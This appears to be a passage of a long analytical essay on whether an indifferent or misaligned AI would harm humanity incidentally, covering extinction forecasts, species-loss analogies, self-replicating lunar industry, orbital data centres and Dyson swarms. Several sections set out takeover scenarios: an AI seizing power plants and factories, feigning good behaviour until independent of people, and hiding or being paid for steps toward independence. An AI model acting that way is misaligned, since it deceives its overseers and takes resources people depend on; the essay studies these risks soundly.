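Countries also don't always have to loosen their rules to keep up with others. The United States cut its sulphur dioxide emissions while its economy grew, and Critch cites research finding that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. But those examples come from a world where voters breathe the air and companies need workers and customers, whereas companies in Critch's story no longer need either group.

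*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) estimates a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable AIs and die out. It gives another 50 percent chance to a slower extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some mixture, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to go along with this slower extinction, having met AI developers who told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. He proposes strengthening industries that serve only people, such as farming and health care, so that someone with money and influence keeps an interest in human survival.

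These are one man's forecasts, and he doesn't divide the 50 percent among the three causes. A commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* reasonably objected that technology advanced enough to run the whole economy without people could also kill them quickly, on purpose or by accident, so slow poisoning would rarely have time to kill them. Pollution seems more likely to weaken people before something else kills them.

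### What people have done to other species

Humans are the only known species with an industry, and they have done most of their damage to other species without meaning to. IPBES reports that about a million of an estimated 8 million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades, and that people have significantly altered three-quarters of the land. It ranks changes in land and sea use as the largest direct cause of nature's decline over the past half-century, followed in order by direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, climate change, pollution and invasive species.

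Judging by that record, a misaligned AI would be more dangerous for the land it built on than for the air pollution it caused. *LIFE* (2025), a paper on mapping extinction risk, cites the Red List of threatened species as showing that agriculture threatens 70 percent of land vertebrates and logging 46 percent. A species can face a listed threat without being close to extinction. Still, farming has harmed animals more than hunting has, even though farmers seldom want anything from the animals they displace.

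IPBES also found that nature is generally declining more slowly on land that Indigenous peoples manage. People tend to look after a place better when they live off it and have some say over what happens to it. An AI that ran the Earth from data centres would control the land without living off it, so it may have less reason to look after it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees as their example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. According to WWF, between 172,700 and 299,700 chimpanzees remain, and they have vanished from four countries. Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017) reports that this decline, the worst of any subspecies, took about a quarter of a century. The main threats are slash-and-burn farming, palm oil and rubber plantations, logging, mining and oil extraction, all of which destroy forest for reasons unrelated to chimpanzees.

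The chimpanzee example is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky and Soares make it, because the IUCN (2016), which keeps the Red List, also blames poaching and infectious disease for the decline. Poachers want the animals for meat or for sale, but an AI would have almost no use for human bodies. Chimpanzees catch human diseases because the two species are so alike, and a machine wouldn't infect people this way. Without poaching and disease, chimpanzees might be declining more slowly, though they would still be losing their forests.

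Hawking's example of an anthill in the way of a dam is a purer case of incidental destruction. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the session in which he gave it. A biologist objected that species compete because evolution has selected them to reproduce, and that an AI might have no such urge. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goals, but he thought a very intelligent one would probably seek survival and resources anyway, which would cause trouble for "humans whose resources get taken away".

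People whose valley is about to be flooded can resist in ways that ants can't. China moved about 1.3 million people before it filled the reservoir of the Three Gorges Dam. Many of them didn't want to go, but they could complain, bargain over compensation and make trouble, and the government had reasons to keep them alive. People can also measure a pollutant years before it kills them, and shut down or sabotage its source. Chimpanzees can't do any of these things. These abilities protect people most early on, while an AI still needs human workers, customers or goodwill. They might be of very little use against an AI that could ignore lawsuits and repair sabotage overnight.

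People have also gone out of their way to save some species. A century ago there were perhaps 100,000 wild tigers. Their number fell below 3,200 in the early 2010s and has since recovered to around 4,500, mostly through efforts in India, Nepal and Bhutan, according to Population Matters' *Vanishing Icons* (2025). In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a finger-length fish. Congress let the dam go ahead the next year, but the fish survived because biologists had moved some of them to other rivers.

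In each case some people cared about the animals and had the power to make others give something up so that the animals could survive. The critic of *The Control Problem* who had pointed to the rest of the Solar System cited India's sacred cows as proof that a more intelligent species can hold back for centuries. Another reader explained the practice economically, saying that a family with too little land for a cow can still keep one by letting it graze elsewhere. A truly indifferent AI would have neither reason to hold back.

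Unlike wild animals, people could also protect themselves by going indoors. A person needs about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, and making it by splitting water takes an average of about 220 watts. Making food from electricity would take about 1.2 kilowatts more. Submarine crews already live for months on air they make and clean themselves. A few thousand people with a reactor, filters and a good workshop could probably outlast almost any of the pollution described here, unless something came to build where they lived.

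## Whether space industry must be started from Earth

AI runs on Earth today, so any industry it builds in space has to start with machines from here. An AI that moved its industry into space early might never need to build where people live, which is roughly what Tipler and Schmidhuber expect. If one rocket-load of machines is enough to start, the AI could leave before it had taken much from anyone. But if it first needs a robot economy as large as the human one, people would have to live through its construction.

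### What a factory on the Moon needs

Most designs for a self-expanding space industry begin on the Moon, which has useful rock, weak gravity and a radio delay short enough for control from Earth. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center modelled one such industry in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). The table's figures for sunlight and radio delay come from that paper.

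| Need | What the Moon offers | What is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Sunlight for up to 70 percent of the month on some polar peaks | Only about 40 percent nearer the equator |
| Ore | Soil rich in oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium; polar ice with hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen | Very little copper |
| Refining | Solar heat and electricity | The factory must recover its acids and use them again |
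| Machine parts | Metal for printing or casting | Printers are slow, and bearings need great precision |
| Chips | Silicon | Almost everything else |
| Repair | Spare parts from the factory itself | Sharp dust, radiation and large swings in temperature |
| Control | Radio from Earth, with a delay of 2.5 seconds there and back | Signals to the asteroid belt take tens of minutes, so machines there must run themselves |

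Digging robots bring soil to a processing plant that separates out oxygen, metals and silicon. Printers and moulds turn the metal into parts, another machine makes solar cells, and robots assemble everything into more diggers, processing plants, printers and robots. Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes, draws 64 kilowatts, and turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts.

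Two decades before his study of grey goo, Freitas helped design a lunar factory for NASA. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculate how much soil such a factory must process for each kilogram of machinery:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the share of some element in the finished machine, *I* is its share in the soil, and *E* is the fraction of it that the plant recovers. Suppose the plant recovers half of every element. If the machine is half iron and the soil is a tenth iron, *R* is 10. If the machine is also 0.5 percent copper and the soil contains 10 parts per million of copper, *R* for copper is 1,000. The factory would have to dig a thousand tonnes of soil for each tonne of machinery, mostly to get copper for its wiring. Using aluminium wiring instead would reduce this to about 10 tonnes.

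Engineers have tested very little of this beyond Earth. NASA's MOXIE instrument made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours.

### Closure

Closure is the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-expanding factory can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that mined its own metal and ran on its own solar panels, but took its instructions from engineers on Earth, would lack closure of information. Full closure also requires the factory to make every kind of part, in large enough quantities and fast enough.

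Adding machines to fill a gap can open new gaps. Suppose a factory has *N* parts, and making each part requires *r* further parts, on average, in additional machines. Those machines need machines of their own, so the total is

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = *N* / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, a factory of 10,000 parts grows to 20,000, and with *r* at 0.99, it grows to a million. If *r* is 1 or more, the parts list never ends and the factory can't reach closure. Nobody knows the smallest set of machines that can fully reproduce itself. The world economy as a whole can, since people and other machines on Earth made every machine in it.

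A factory that can't make all of its own machinery, and so lacks full closure, still greatly reduces the mass that must be launched from Earth. At 70 percent closure by weight, each new tonne of machinery needs 300 kilograms from Earth, and at 99 percent it needs 10 kilograms. But these imports have to grow as fast as the factory does. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-complete closure the most critical issue for machines that copy themselves.

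### Why chips come last

Chips are light and hard to make, so a young space industry has reason to import them from Earth. Electronics account for about 390 kilograms, or 5 percent, of the first 7.7 tonnes in Metzger and colleagues' proposal.

To make a chip, a factory purifies silicon until it has less than about one foreign atom in a billion, grows it into a crystal and slices it into wafers. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, etches away the exposed or unexposed parts and adds traces of other elements. It repeats many of these steps, layer by layer, for about three months. The machine that projects the finest patterns weighs 150 tonnes or more and has about 100,000 parts, including lenses, lasers and chips. NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory allotted about 7 tonnes in total for making electronics.

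The chips of 1980 were far simpler, though. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. Simple chips could do many jobs on the Moon, such as running a digger or a furnace, but they couldn't run an advanced AI. An AI could therefore keep its own computers on Earth and direct the machines on the Moon by radio. This would let it start early, but it would need the Earth's power stations and chip factories for longer.

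Precision parts raise a similar difficulty. Grinding a good ball bearing takes measuring instruments and a machine that already has good bearings. Freitas and Zachary call the parts that must be imported "vitamin parts", because the factory needs only a small amount of them but can't do without them. Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves put the imported parts at 4 to 10 percent by weight.

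### Three designs

The first detailed design came from a 1980 NASA summer study, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. A 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Five robots melt soil with focused sunlight to pave the ground, while others dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory. Chemical plants, workshops and assembly robots work under a roof of solar cells, with the main computer partly buried for protection. After a year of setup, the factory makes 100 tonnes of its own components annually.

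The study's members picked 100 tonnes partly because it was about what four Apollo missions could have landed, and Freitas and Zachary describe the replication time of one year as a trial value. The design is therefore weak evidence about how fast such a factory would grow, though it is good evidence that engineers saw no fundamental obstacle. Storing a full description of the seed, which would take about 272 billion bits, was one of the design's difficulties, but that much data now fits on a cheap memory card.

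Metzger and colleagues propose launching only part of a seed. The first machines, sent from Earth, can't copy themselves, so they build a second generation that is cruder and two and a half times as heavy for the same work. Later generations take roughly two years each and become more advanced, much as industry has since the 1700s. The third imports its chips and makes the other 90 percent of its electronics. The fourth builds clean laboratories and chip-making machines, the fifth makes its own chips, and the sixth imports nothing. People operate the early robots by remote control from Earth.

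In the slower version of their model, 12 tonnes from Earth grow into 156 tonnes of machinery with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. If lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass of imported chips in the model grows exponentially and within a few decades becomes too expensive to launch.

The model is a set of spreadsheets, and Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. It leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying the people who operate them. Its results are also sensitive to ordinary difficulties. Growth falls more than tenfold if there is sunlight for 40 percent of the month instead of 70. If the printers were only as fast as the commercial ones surveyed, each generation could take ten years. The step from crude electronics to modern chips is the least convincing, because the model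 only sets targets for it. Metzger and colleagues expected that, after a couple more decades of progress, robots would build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a spacecraft, based on current and near-term technology, that could reproduce about 70 percent of its own mass. It would weigh less than 100 kilograms and carry microchips for its copies, because printers that can make solar cells and electronics each weigh more than the whole spacecraft. The design would pay for itself only on missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

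| Design | Mass from Earth | Closure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | 100 tonnes | Aims at 100 percent | Copies itself in a year, by assumption |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes | Reaches 100 percent in the sixth generation | Later triples every year |
| Borgue and Hein | Under 100 kilograms for the first probe | 70 percent | Stops when the imported chips run out |

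Borgue and Hein also wrote that the AI of their time could not run a large self-copying factory. An AI that could escape human control might well be able to run one, but it would still need heavy equipment and pure chemicals to make chips.

### From a seed to the size of Earth's industry

The doubling time is how long an industrial system takes to build as much capacity as it already has. If it stays constant at *T*, an industry that starts with capacity *C*₀ reaches capacity *C* after

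*t* = *T* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

In Freitas and Zachary's design, a thousand seeds generate about 2 billion watts, or 20 kilowatts for each tonne of machinery. At that ratio, an industry would need a billion tonnes of machinery to use as much power as humanity does now. The next table gives the time to reach that size. Its one-kilogram seed represents molecular machinery that nobody has built.

| Seed | Doublings | Doubling every month | Every year | Every five years |
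|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 40 | 3.3 years | 40 years | 199 years |
| 100 tonnes | 23 | 1.9 years | 23 years | 116 years |
| 10,000 tonnes | 17 | 1.4 years | 17 years | 83 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 50 years |

The time space industry takes to grow depends much more on its doubling time than on the mass of the seed. Making the seed ten times as heavy saves 3.3 doublings, which is about three months if the industry doubles monthly and 17 years if it doubles every five years. An AI whose industry doubles slowly therefore has a much stronger reason to build a great deal on Earth before it leaves.

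Freitas and Zachary speed up growth by having all the machines work together on the next copy. The second copy then takes half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, so the number of factories doubles about every eight months. After 18 years, output passes 4 billion tonnes a year, which they compared with the output of all human industry at the time. If each factory built only its own copy, output after 18 years would be about 13 million tonnes, roughly 1/300 as much. Metzger and colleagues also assume fast growth. Their fifth-generation industry uses 10^15 joules a year, and if its energy use then triples annually, it overtakes that of the United States in 11 years.

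A doubling time of one month would be hard to achieve with the machines in these designs. A 300-kilogram printer that prints 0.1 kilograms an hour, with power 70 percent of the time, takes about six months to print its own weight. An industry of such printers can't double faster than that, even if they only have to print more printers. Printing ten times as fast would cut this to about 18 days, but the industry would also have to copy its furnaces, robots and chip factories. A doubling time of one to five years seems more plausible for early factories on the Moon, though a very capable AI might find much better designs.

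If the industry still had to import some parts from Earth, those imports would become expensive long before it reached a billion tonnes. At 99 percent closure, building a billion tonnes of machinery would take 10 million tonnes of imports. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing a tonne on the Moon requires launching four tonnes into low Earth orbit. At $1,000 per kilogram launched, launching the imports would cost $40 trillion, about a third of the world's yearly economic output, and half of that would be spent during the industry's last doubling in size. Importing only bare chips and making the rest of the electronics locally might cut the weight of imports a hundredfold, but if the industry doubled every year, that would delay the problem by less than seven years.

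### Data centres in orbit in late 2026

Companies are already moving some computing into space, but nobody is making computers there. Starcloud, an American start-up, put an Nvidia AI processor into orbit in November 2025 and trained and ran small language models on it. Google launched a prototype for Project Suncatcher on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket on October 1, 2026. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google built the prototype with the satellite company Planet and that it carries four of Google's AI chips.

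Google is using a small test satellite to learn how its chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. Ruwitch and Brumfiel (2026), in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, describe the satellite as the size of a fridge. It runs its chips for 15 minutes at a time and then shuts them down to cool, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. Larger radiators would let the chips run without a break, but the radiators and the pipes that carry heat to them would add weight.

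The planned constellations are far larger than any in orbit. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved up to a million of SpaceX's Starmind satellites. Each would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). The FCC attached conditions to the approval and deferred a decision on part of the application (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). SpaceX must deploy the first satellites by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*, 2026) and all million by 2040 (Inquisitr, *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*, 2026). Blue Origin applied in March for 51,600 satellites of its own.

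In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. That looks early given current launch costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate from the investment firm ARK that SpaceX's launch costs have fallen by 95 percent since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram. If a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for every kilowatt it supplies, launching a kilowatt costs $10,000, while buying a kilowatt of continuous power on the ground for five years costs about $2,200 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launch costs would have to fall to around $220 per kilogram to match that, not counting the price of the satellite. A company that can't get a grid connection might pay the difference anyway.

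If each Starmind satellite drew 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts, nearly twice the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025. Moving that much computing into orbit would spare farmland, rivers and power grids. It would not make memory chips cheaper, because the satellites would need chips from the same factories. Their rockets, radiators, solar panels and fuel also come from Earth, so although the satellites collect their own energy, none of their parts are made in space.

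Orbital data centres can also affect the environment people share. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers (2026)* reports concerns from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, interference with astronomy, and the atmospheric effects of old satellites burning up. If a million satellites weighed a tonne each and lasted five years, 200,000 tonnes would burn up each year, compared with perhaps 15,000 tonnes of natural dust arriving from space.

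### A small seed or a large one

The objectors have a good case on weight and fuel. SpaceX's Starship, a large rocket still in development, burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift about 100 tonnes into low orbit. Landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon might take four such flights. Their methane would contain about 60 gigawatt-hours of energy, which Microsoft's Fairwater data centre would use in less than a day. At $1,000 per kilogram lifted to low orbit, the four flights would cost about $400 million, compared with the $4 billion that Metzger and colleagues calculated at older prices.

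Even a much larger seed of a million tonnes would take little from the Earth. The world's carmakers produce that weight in cars about every three days. Landing it on the Moon would take about 40,000 flights and 1.4 percent of a year's natural gas, so an AI would not need to cover farmland with solar panels to do it. The bottleneck would be the number of flights. Finishing in five years would require 22 a day, while SpaceX launched about 165 Falcon rockets in all of 2025.

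But these figures leave out the industry that designs, builds and tests the seed. An AI that wanted an automated chip factory on the Moon would probably build one on Earth first, where it could fix mistakes without waiting for a rocket. It would need mines, refineries and power stations that ran without people, or people willing to run them. Most of this equipment already exists, so the AI could take over plants instead of building new ones. If it did, people would lose electricity, water and manufactured goods they now use, even if the AI cleared no new land.

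A maximiser might also stay on Earth because its industry could grow faster here at first. It puts each new factory where it will lead to the most factories later. Earth already has roads, ports, rich ores, plentiful water and suppliers of every spare part, so a new factory here could well copy itself faster than one on the Moon. The Moon would become the better site once it had its own suppliers, or once crowding and heat slowed growth on Earth. By then, growth on Earth might already have harmed people badly.

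Leaving Earth early would not by itself stop the machines left behind from multiplying. Suppose an AI lands a 100-tonne seed on the Moon and also runs an industry on Earth that starts with the 55 gigawatts today's data centres use. If both double every year, the lunar industry takes 23 years to match humanity's present energy use, while the industry on Earth passes that level in less than nine. After about 17 and a half years, the waste heat from the industry on Earth is enough to warm the planet by 6°C. Leaving early helps people only if the AI also stops growing on Earth, or if its space industry grows so fast that Earth no longer matters to its plans.

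If industry doubled every month on the Moon and every year on Earth, lunar industry would overtake Earth's in about a year and four months. The AI might then lose very little by leaving Earth alone. Whether it would accept even a small loss depends on how it values delay. It might next turn to larger stores of metal, such as the planet Mercury.

The AI would have other reasons to keep using the Earth. Factories and power stations here would keep producing after the first rockets left, and the AI would gain nothing by scrapping them. Computers that work closely together benefit from being near each other, and a radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon. Until there were chip factories in space, every new processor used there would have to come from Earth. All these reasons could weaken over time, but they would be strongest in the early years, when people had the most to lose.

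### How long machines would need people

Richards and colleagues expect an AI to recognise that it needs the people who supply its power and chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, likewise argues that killing everyone would currently destroy the AI too. An AI without people would soon need new processors, which come from a worldwide supply chain with only a few companies at each step. Much of the knowledge needed to make them exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

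An AI could try to work out all these skills for itself, but AI Impacts argues that it would have to practise them before it could be sure it had learned them, and that people would notice a machine making semiconductors more easily than one lying. The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need a great many of them in many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have much less reason to seize resources.

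A reader objected that the essay overstates the difficulties by ignoring obvious partial solutions. One might be for the AI to stay small. If it needed only 10,000 processors, it could power them with about a square kilometre of solar panels, plus batteries for the night. With a few capable robots, it could replace broken processors with some of the millions that manufacturers have already shipped. It might survive for decades this way and slowly rebuild industry, although it would give up years of growth.

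The argument from detection also depends on people being alarmed. Companies want automated chip factories and power stations because automation saves money. AI Impacts says that asking an AI to design self-copying space probes would be obviously dangerous, but Metzger and colleagues propose a self-expanding robotic industry across the Solar System to benefit humanity. An AI might not have to hide its steps towards independence if its owners were paying for them.

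In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT's business school model how this protection might fade. They treat AI systems as competing lineages that multiply when people deploy them. The copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one fault can bring down many at once. Each copy either helps people and multiplies somewhat more slowly, or devotes all its resources to multiplying. After a failure, people may restore the copies that helped them.

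A simplified example with invented numbers shows why AI copies that help people can outgrow selfish ones. Suppose selfish copies double in a normal year and helpful ones multiply by 1.8. In one year out of ten, a shared failure leaves 1 percent of the selfish copies, while people restore 80 percent of the helpful ones. Over ten years, the selfish lineage grows about 5-fold and the helpful one about 159-fold. But if the selfish copies learn to restore 90 percent of themselves, they grow about 461-fold and outgrow the helpful ones.

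Lo and Zhao find that the protection works only if people can accurately recognise the helpful copies and AI still depends enough on people to restore it. AI may become less dependent by investing in repairing itself, or by becoming so numerous that human help makes little difference to each system. Recognition may fail because the people who check AI behaviour do the work while everyone benefits, so some may stop checking. Natural selection can also favour some helpfulness, but too little for people to survive. In their model, if AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, which prevents it from driving humanity extinct.

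The model describes selection among many systems and does not cover a system that plans ahead. A misaligned AI that expected to become independent could behave well until then without valuing people at all. Its dependence on people would still delay the danger, because it would have to keep enough of them alive and cooperative. Those people might be a small share of humanity, though, since chip factories and power grids employ millions of people rather than billions. The delay would be shorter if people automated those industries faster.

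### Developing space to reduce competition

The economics writer Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, accepts that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone but is not very afraid of it. In a passage that Marginal Revolution reprints in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he proposes speeding up space development so that humans and AIs compete less over scarce resources. Like Schmidhuber, he thinks space suits machines better than people. Smith also suggests letting AIs change their own goals, since an AI that could make itself content would have no use for endless land or energy.

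His space proposal has the advantage of not relying on the AI's kindness. If an AI can get power more easily in orbit than from farmland, it has less reason to take the farmland. Governments could also begin now. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity (2016)* estimates that a lunar outpost and the hardware for a first industry would together cost less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner countries.

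The proposal works best for AIs that obey the law and buy what they need, because they would respond to prices. It offers less protection against an indifferent AI, which could use both Earth and space. Developing space could even make people less safe. A lunar industry with its own chip factories would free AI from depending on human workers, and a misaligned AI that seized it would be hard to reach. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have a lasting lead over every other nation, which could encourage governments to hurry.

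These effects depend on what people build first. Solar panels and data centres in orbit would relieve pressure on land and water while AI still relied on chips, launches and repairs from Earth. Automated chip factories on the Moon would relieve that pressure much less, because today's chip plants occupy little land, but would remove one of the main reasons for an AI to keep people alive.

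## Collectors around the Sun and the light that reaches Earth

Machines that had left Earth could still harm people by blocking sunlight. An industry that kept doubling in space would eventually need a large share of the Sun's output. The usual design for this is a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors, each in its own orbit around the Sun. Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), he first wrote of a "spherical shell", but he knew that a solid shell would be unstable and soon explained that he meant a swarm.

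A swarm gives off the energy it collects from sunlight as waste heat, in the form of infrared radiation that Dyson wanted astronomers to look for around other stars. Earth could therefore lose light, gain heat, or both, depending mainly on whether the collectors are inside or outside Earth's orbit.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan is in *Eternity in six hours* by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to show that a civilisation able to use a whole star's energy could easily spread to other galaxies, which makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. They would build the swarm out of Mercury, which is mostly metal and close to the Sun.

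Solar panels on Mercury first power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space. Factories there turn the material into collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to launch more material. The plan depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The project starts with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury | Who builds the first automated mines and factories |
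| Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as power | How Mercury gets rid of the heat |
| A tenth of that power lifts material, at about 9 million joules per kilogram | How much energy refining the rock really takes |
| Turning rock into a working collector takes five years | Whether factories can keep up as the work grows |
| Half of Mercury is suitable for collectors | What to do with the rest |

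Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as large as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

The result is not very sensitive to the energy figures. Under these assumptions, a square metre of collector can lift enough material in a year for more than 100 square metres of new collectors, so the five-year wait is the main limit on growth. If lifting took ten times as much energy, the schedule would be only about 60 percent longer.

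Heat is a more serious difficulty. Power beamed to Mercury warms the planet, which can lose the heat only by radiating it. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* argues that the launchers would melt before the work was finished. At about 2,000 K, roughly where the planet's rock and iron melt, Mercury's surface would radiate 6.7 × 10^19 watts. If as much power went into lifting material as into heat, removing the planet would take about 850 years at that temperature. At 4,000 K, near the highest melting point of any known material, it would take about 53 years.

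Thinner collectors would avoid most of this delay, according to the same essay. A swarm that used only 1 percent of Mercury would need about 14 years of lifting at 2,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to be mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The 31-year estimate is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that an automated industry could build a swarm.

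### How much warning Earth would get

On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, people would see little change in the sunlight until very late. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and with their efficiencies, the collectors have to catch 30 times that much energy from sunlight. Spread over the last four years of mining, that energy averages 0.1 percent of the Sun's output, which is about how much the Sun's brightness varies over its 11-year cycle.

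When the last of Mercury's material had been removed, most of it would still be in the factories. It would go into orbit as finished collectors over the next five years, and nearly all the dimming would happen during that time. Satellites can measure a 0.1 percent change in sunlight, and Mercury's disappearance would be visible through telescopes well before the dimming reached that level. But by the time it did, the AI would have about 7 billion times as much power as humanity uses now.

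### Dark but not necessarily frozen

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) warns that a Dyson sphere would reduce the energy reaching Earth's surface and make the survival of other life much less probable. The conclusion about survival is right for a complete swarm of collectors inside Earth's orbit, but the total energy reaching Earth might hardly fall. The swarm would have to shed its heat outwards, and Earth would receive that heat as infrared radiation, which plants cannot use.

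It is hard to estimate how cold Earth would get, because Earth reflects less infrared than visible light, but its atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared high up, before it could warm the ground. A rough energy balance puts the average temperature near freezing, or about 25°C below that if the AI sent a third of the energy out of the Solar System. Crops would fail in either case because there would be no visible light.

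Leaving a gap for sunlight would instead overheat Earth. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that Earth would then receive its normal sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared from the swarm. This would more than double the heat Earth absorbs, far beyond the point where the oceans would start to evaporate.

To spare Earth, an AI would also have to keep this heat away from it. It could aim the swarm's radiators elsewhere, or put a reflecting shield about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth on the side facing the Sun, with a hole in the middle for sunlight. To block the heat from a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the shield would need a radius of about 630,000 kilometres, but its area would be only about 0.003% of the swarm's.

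### A swarm of solar panels

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), Ian Marius Peters, a solar-energy researcher in Germany, studied collectors made of ordinary solar cells, which work badly when hot. Peters found that only a sphere around the Sun larger than Earth's orbit, which is 1 astronomical unit (AU) from the Sun, could keep its cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue.

A complete sphere of solar cells at 1 AU would run at around 400 K, and the cells would be no more than 25 percent efficient, according to pv magazine. That temperature agrees with the 394 K calculated for a black sphere that absorbs all the Sun's light and radiates it outwards. At Mercury's distance, the same kind of sphere would reach 633 K. Armstrong and Sandberg's design can work that close to the Sun because it concentrates light mainly onto heat engines, which can run hot.

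Moving the collectors outside Earth's orbit leaves the sunlight alone but surrounds Earth with warm panels. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that by Peters's calculation a complete outer swarm would warm Earth by 140°C. The simple formula for waste heat gives a similar result. If *a* is the sphere's radius in AU, its inner surface sends about 1,361/*a*² watts to each square metre of Earth, on top of the 240 watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs:

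*T* = 288 × (1 + 1,361 / 240*a*²)^(1/4)

| Radius of a complete black sphere | Warming of Earth |
|---|---|
| Just over 1 AU | 175°C |
| 1.2 AU | 140°C |
| 2.13 AU | 65°C |
| 11.6 AU, beyond Saturn | 3°C |

Protecting Earth only by placing the collectors far from the Sun would therefore take a lot of material. Covering a sphere at 11.6 AU with solar cells as thin as today's would need about three times the Earth's mass in silicon.

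Peters instead proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 AU that covers 22 percent of the sphere. It would generate 1.56 × 10^25 watts, or 4 percent of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3°C. The coverage and output figures are consistent if the cells are about 18 percent efficient. The warming figure depends on the panels shedding most of their heat outwards, which a black outer coating could help them do. If they radiated equally from both faces, the formula would give about 8°C. Climate feedbacks could also raise the warming considerably above 3°C, and Peters thinks Earth would need some way to control its temperature.

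The partial swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon. Mercury is only about 30 percent silicate rock, so it could supply perhaps a fifth of this. Unless the cells were made thinner, the rest would have to come from larger bodies such as the Earth, which contains about seven times the silicon needed. A swarm placed where it did little harm to Earth's climate could therefore still give an indifferent AI a reason to mine the Earth.

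### What it would take to leave Earth its light

The usual figure for Earth's share of sunlight, 4.5 × 10^-10, is correct, but a gap covering that fraction of a sphere of collectors would be too small to let all of that light through. Light bound for Earth comes from every part of the Sun's disc, which is 109 times as wide as Earth, and converges along the way. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, people on Earth would see only a tiny spot of the Sun through such a gap. They would get about one 30,000th of normal sunlight, equal to the light of about thirteen full Moons.

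At a fraction *x* of the distance from the Sun to the Earth, the light bound for Earth fits inside a circle of radius

*r* = (1 − *x*)*R*ₛ + *xR*

where *R*ₛ is the Sun's radius and *R* is the Earth's. At Mercury's distance *x* is 0.387, so *r* is about 429,000 kilometres. That circle covers 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, some 30,000 times the usual figure. Most of the light passing through it would miss Earth, but other collectors farther out could catch much of that.

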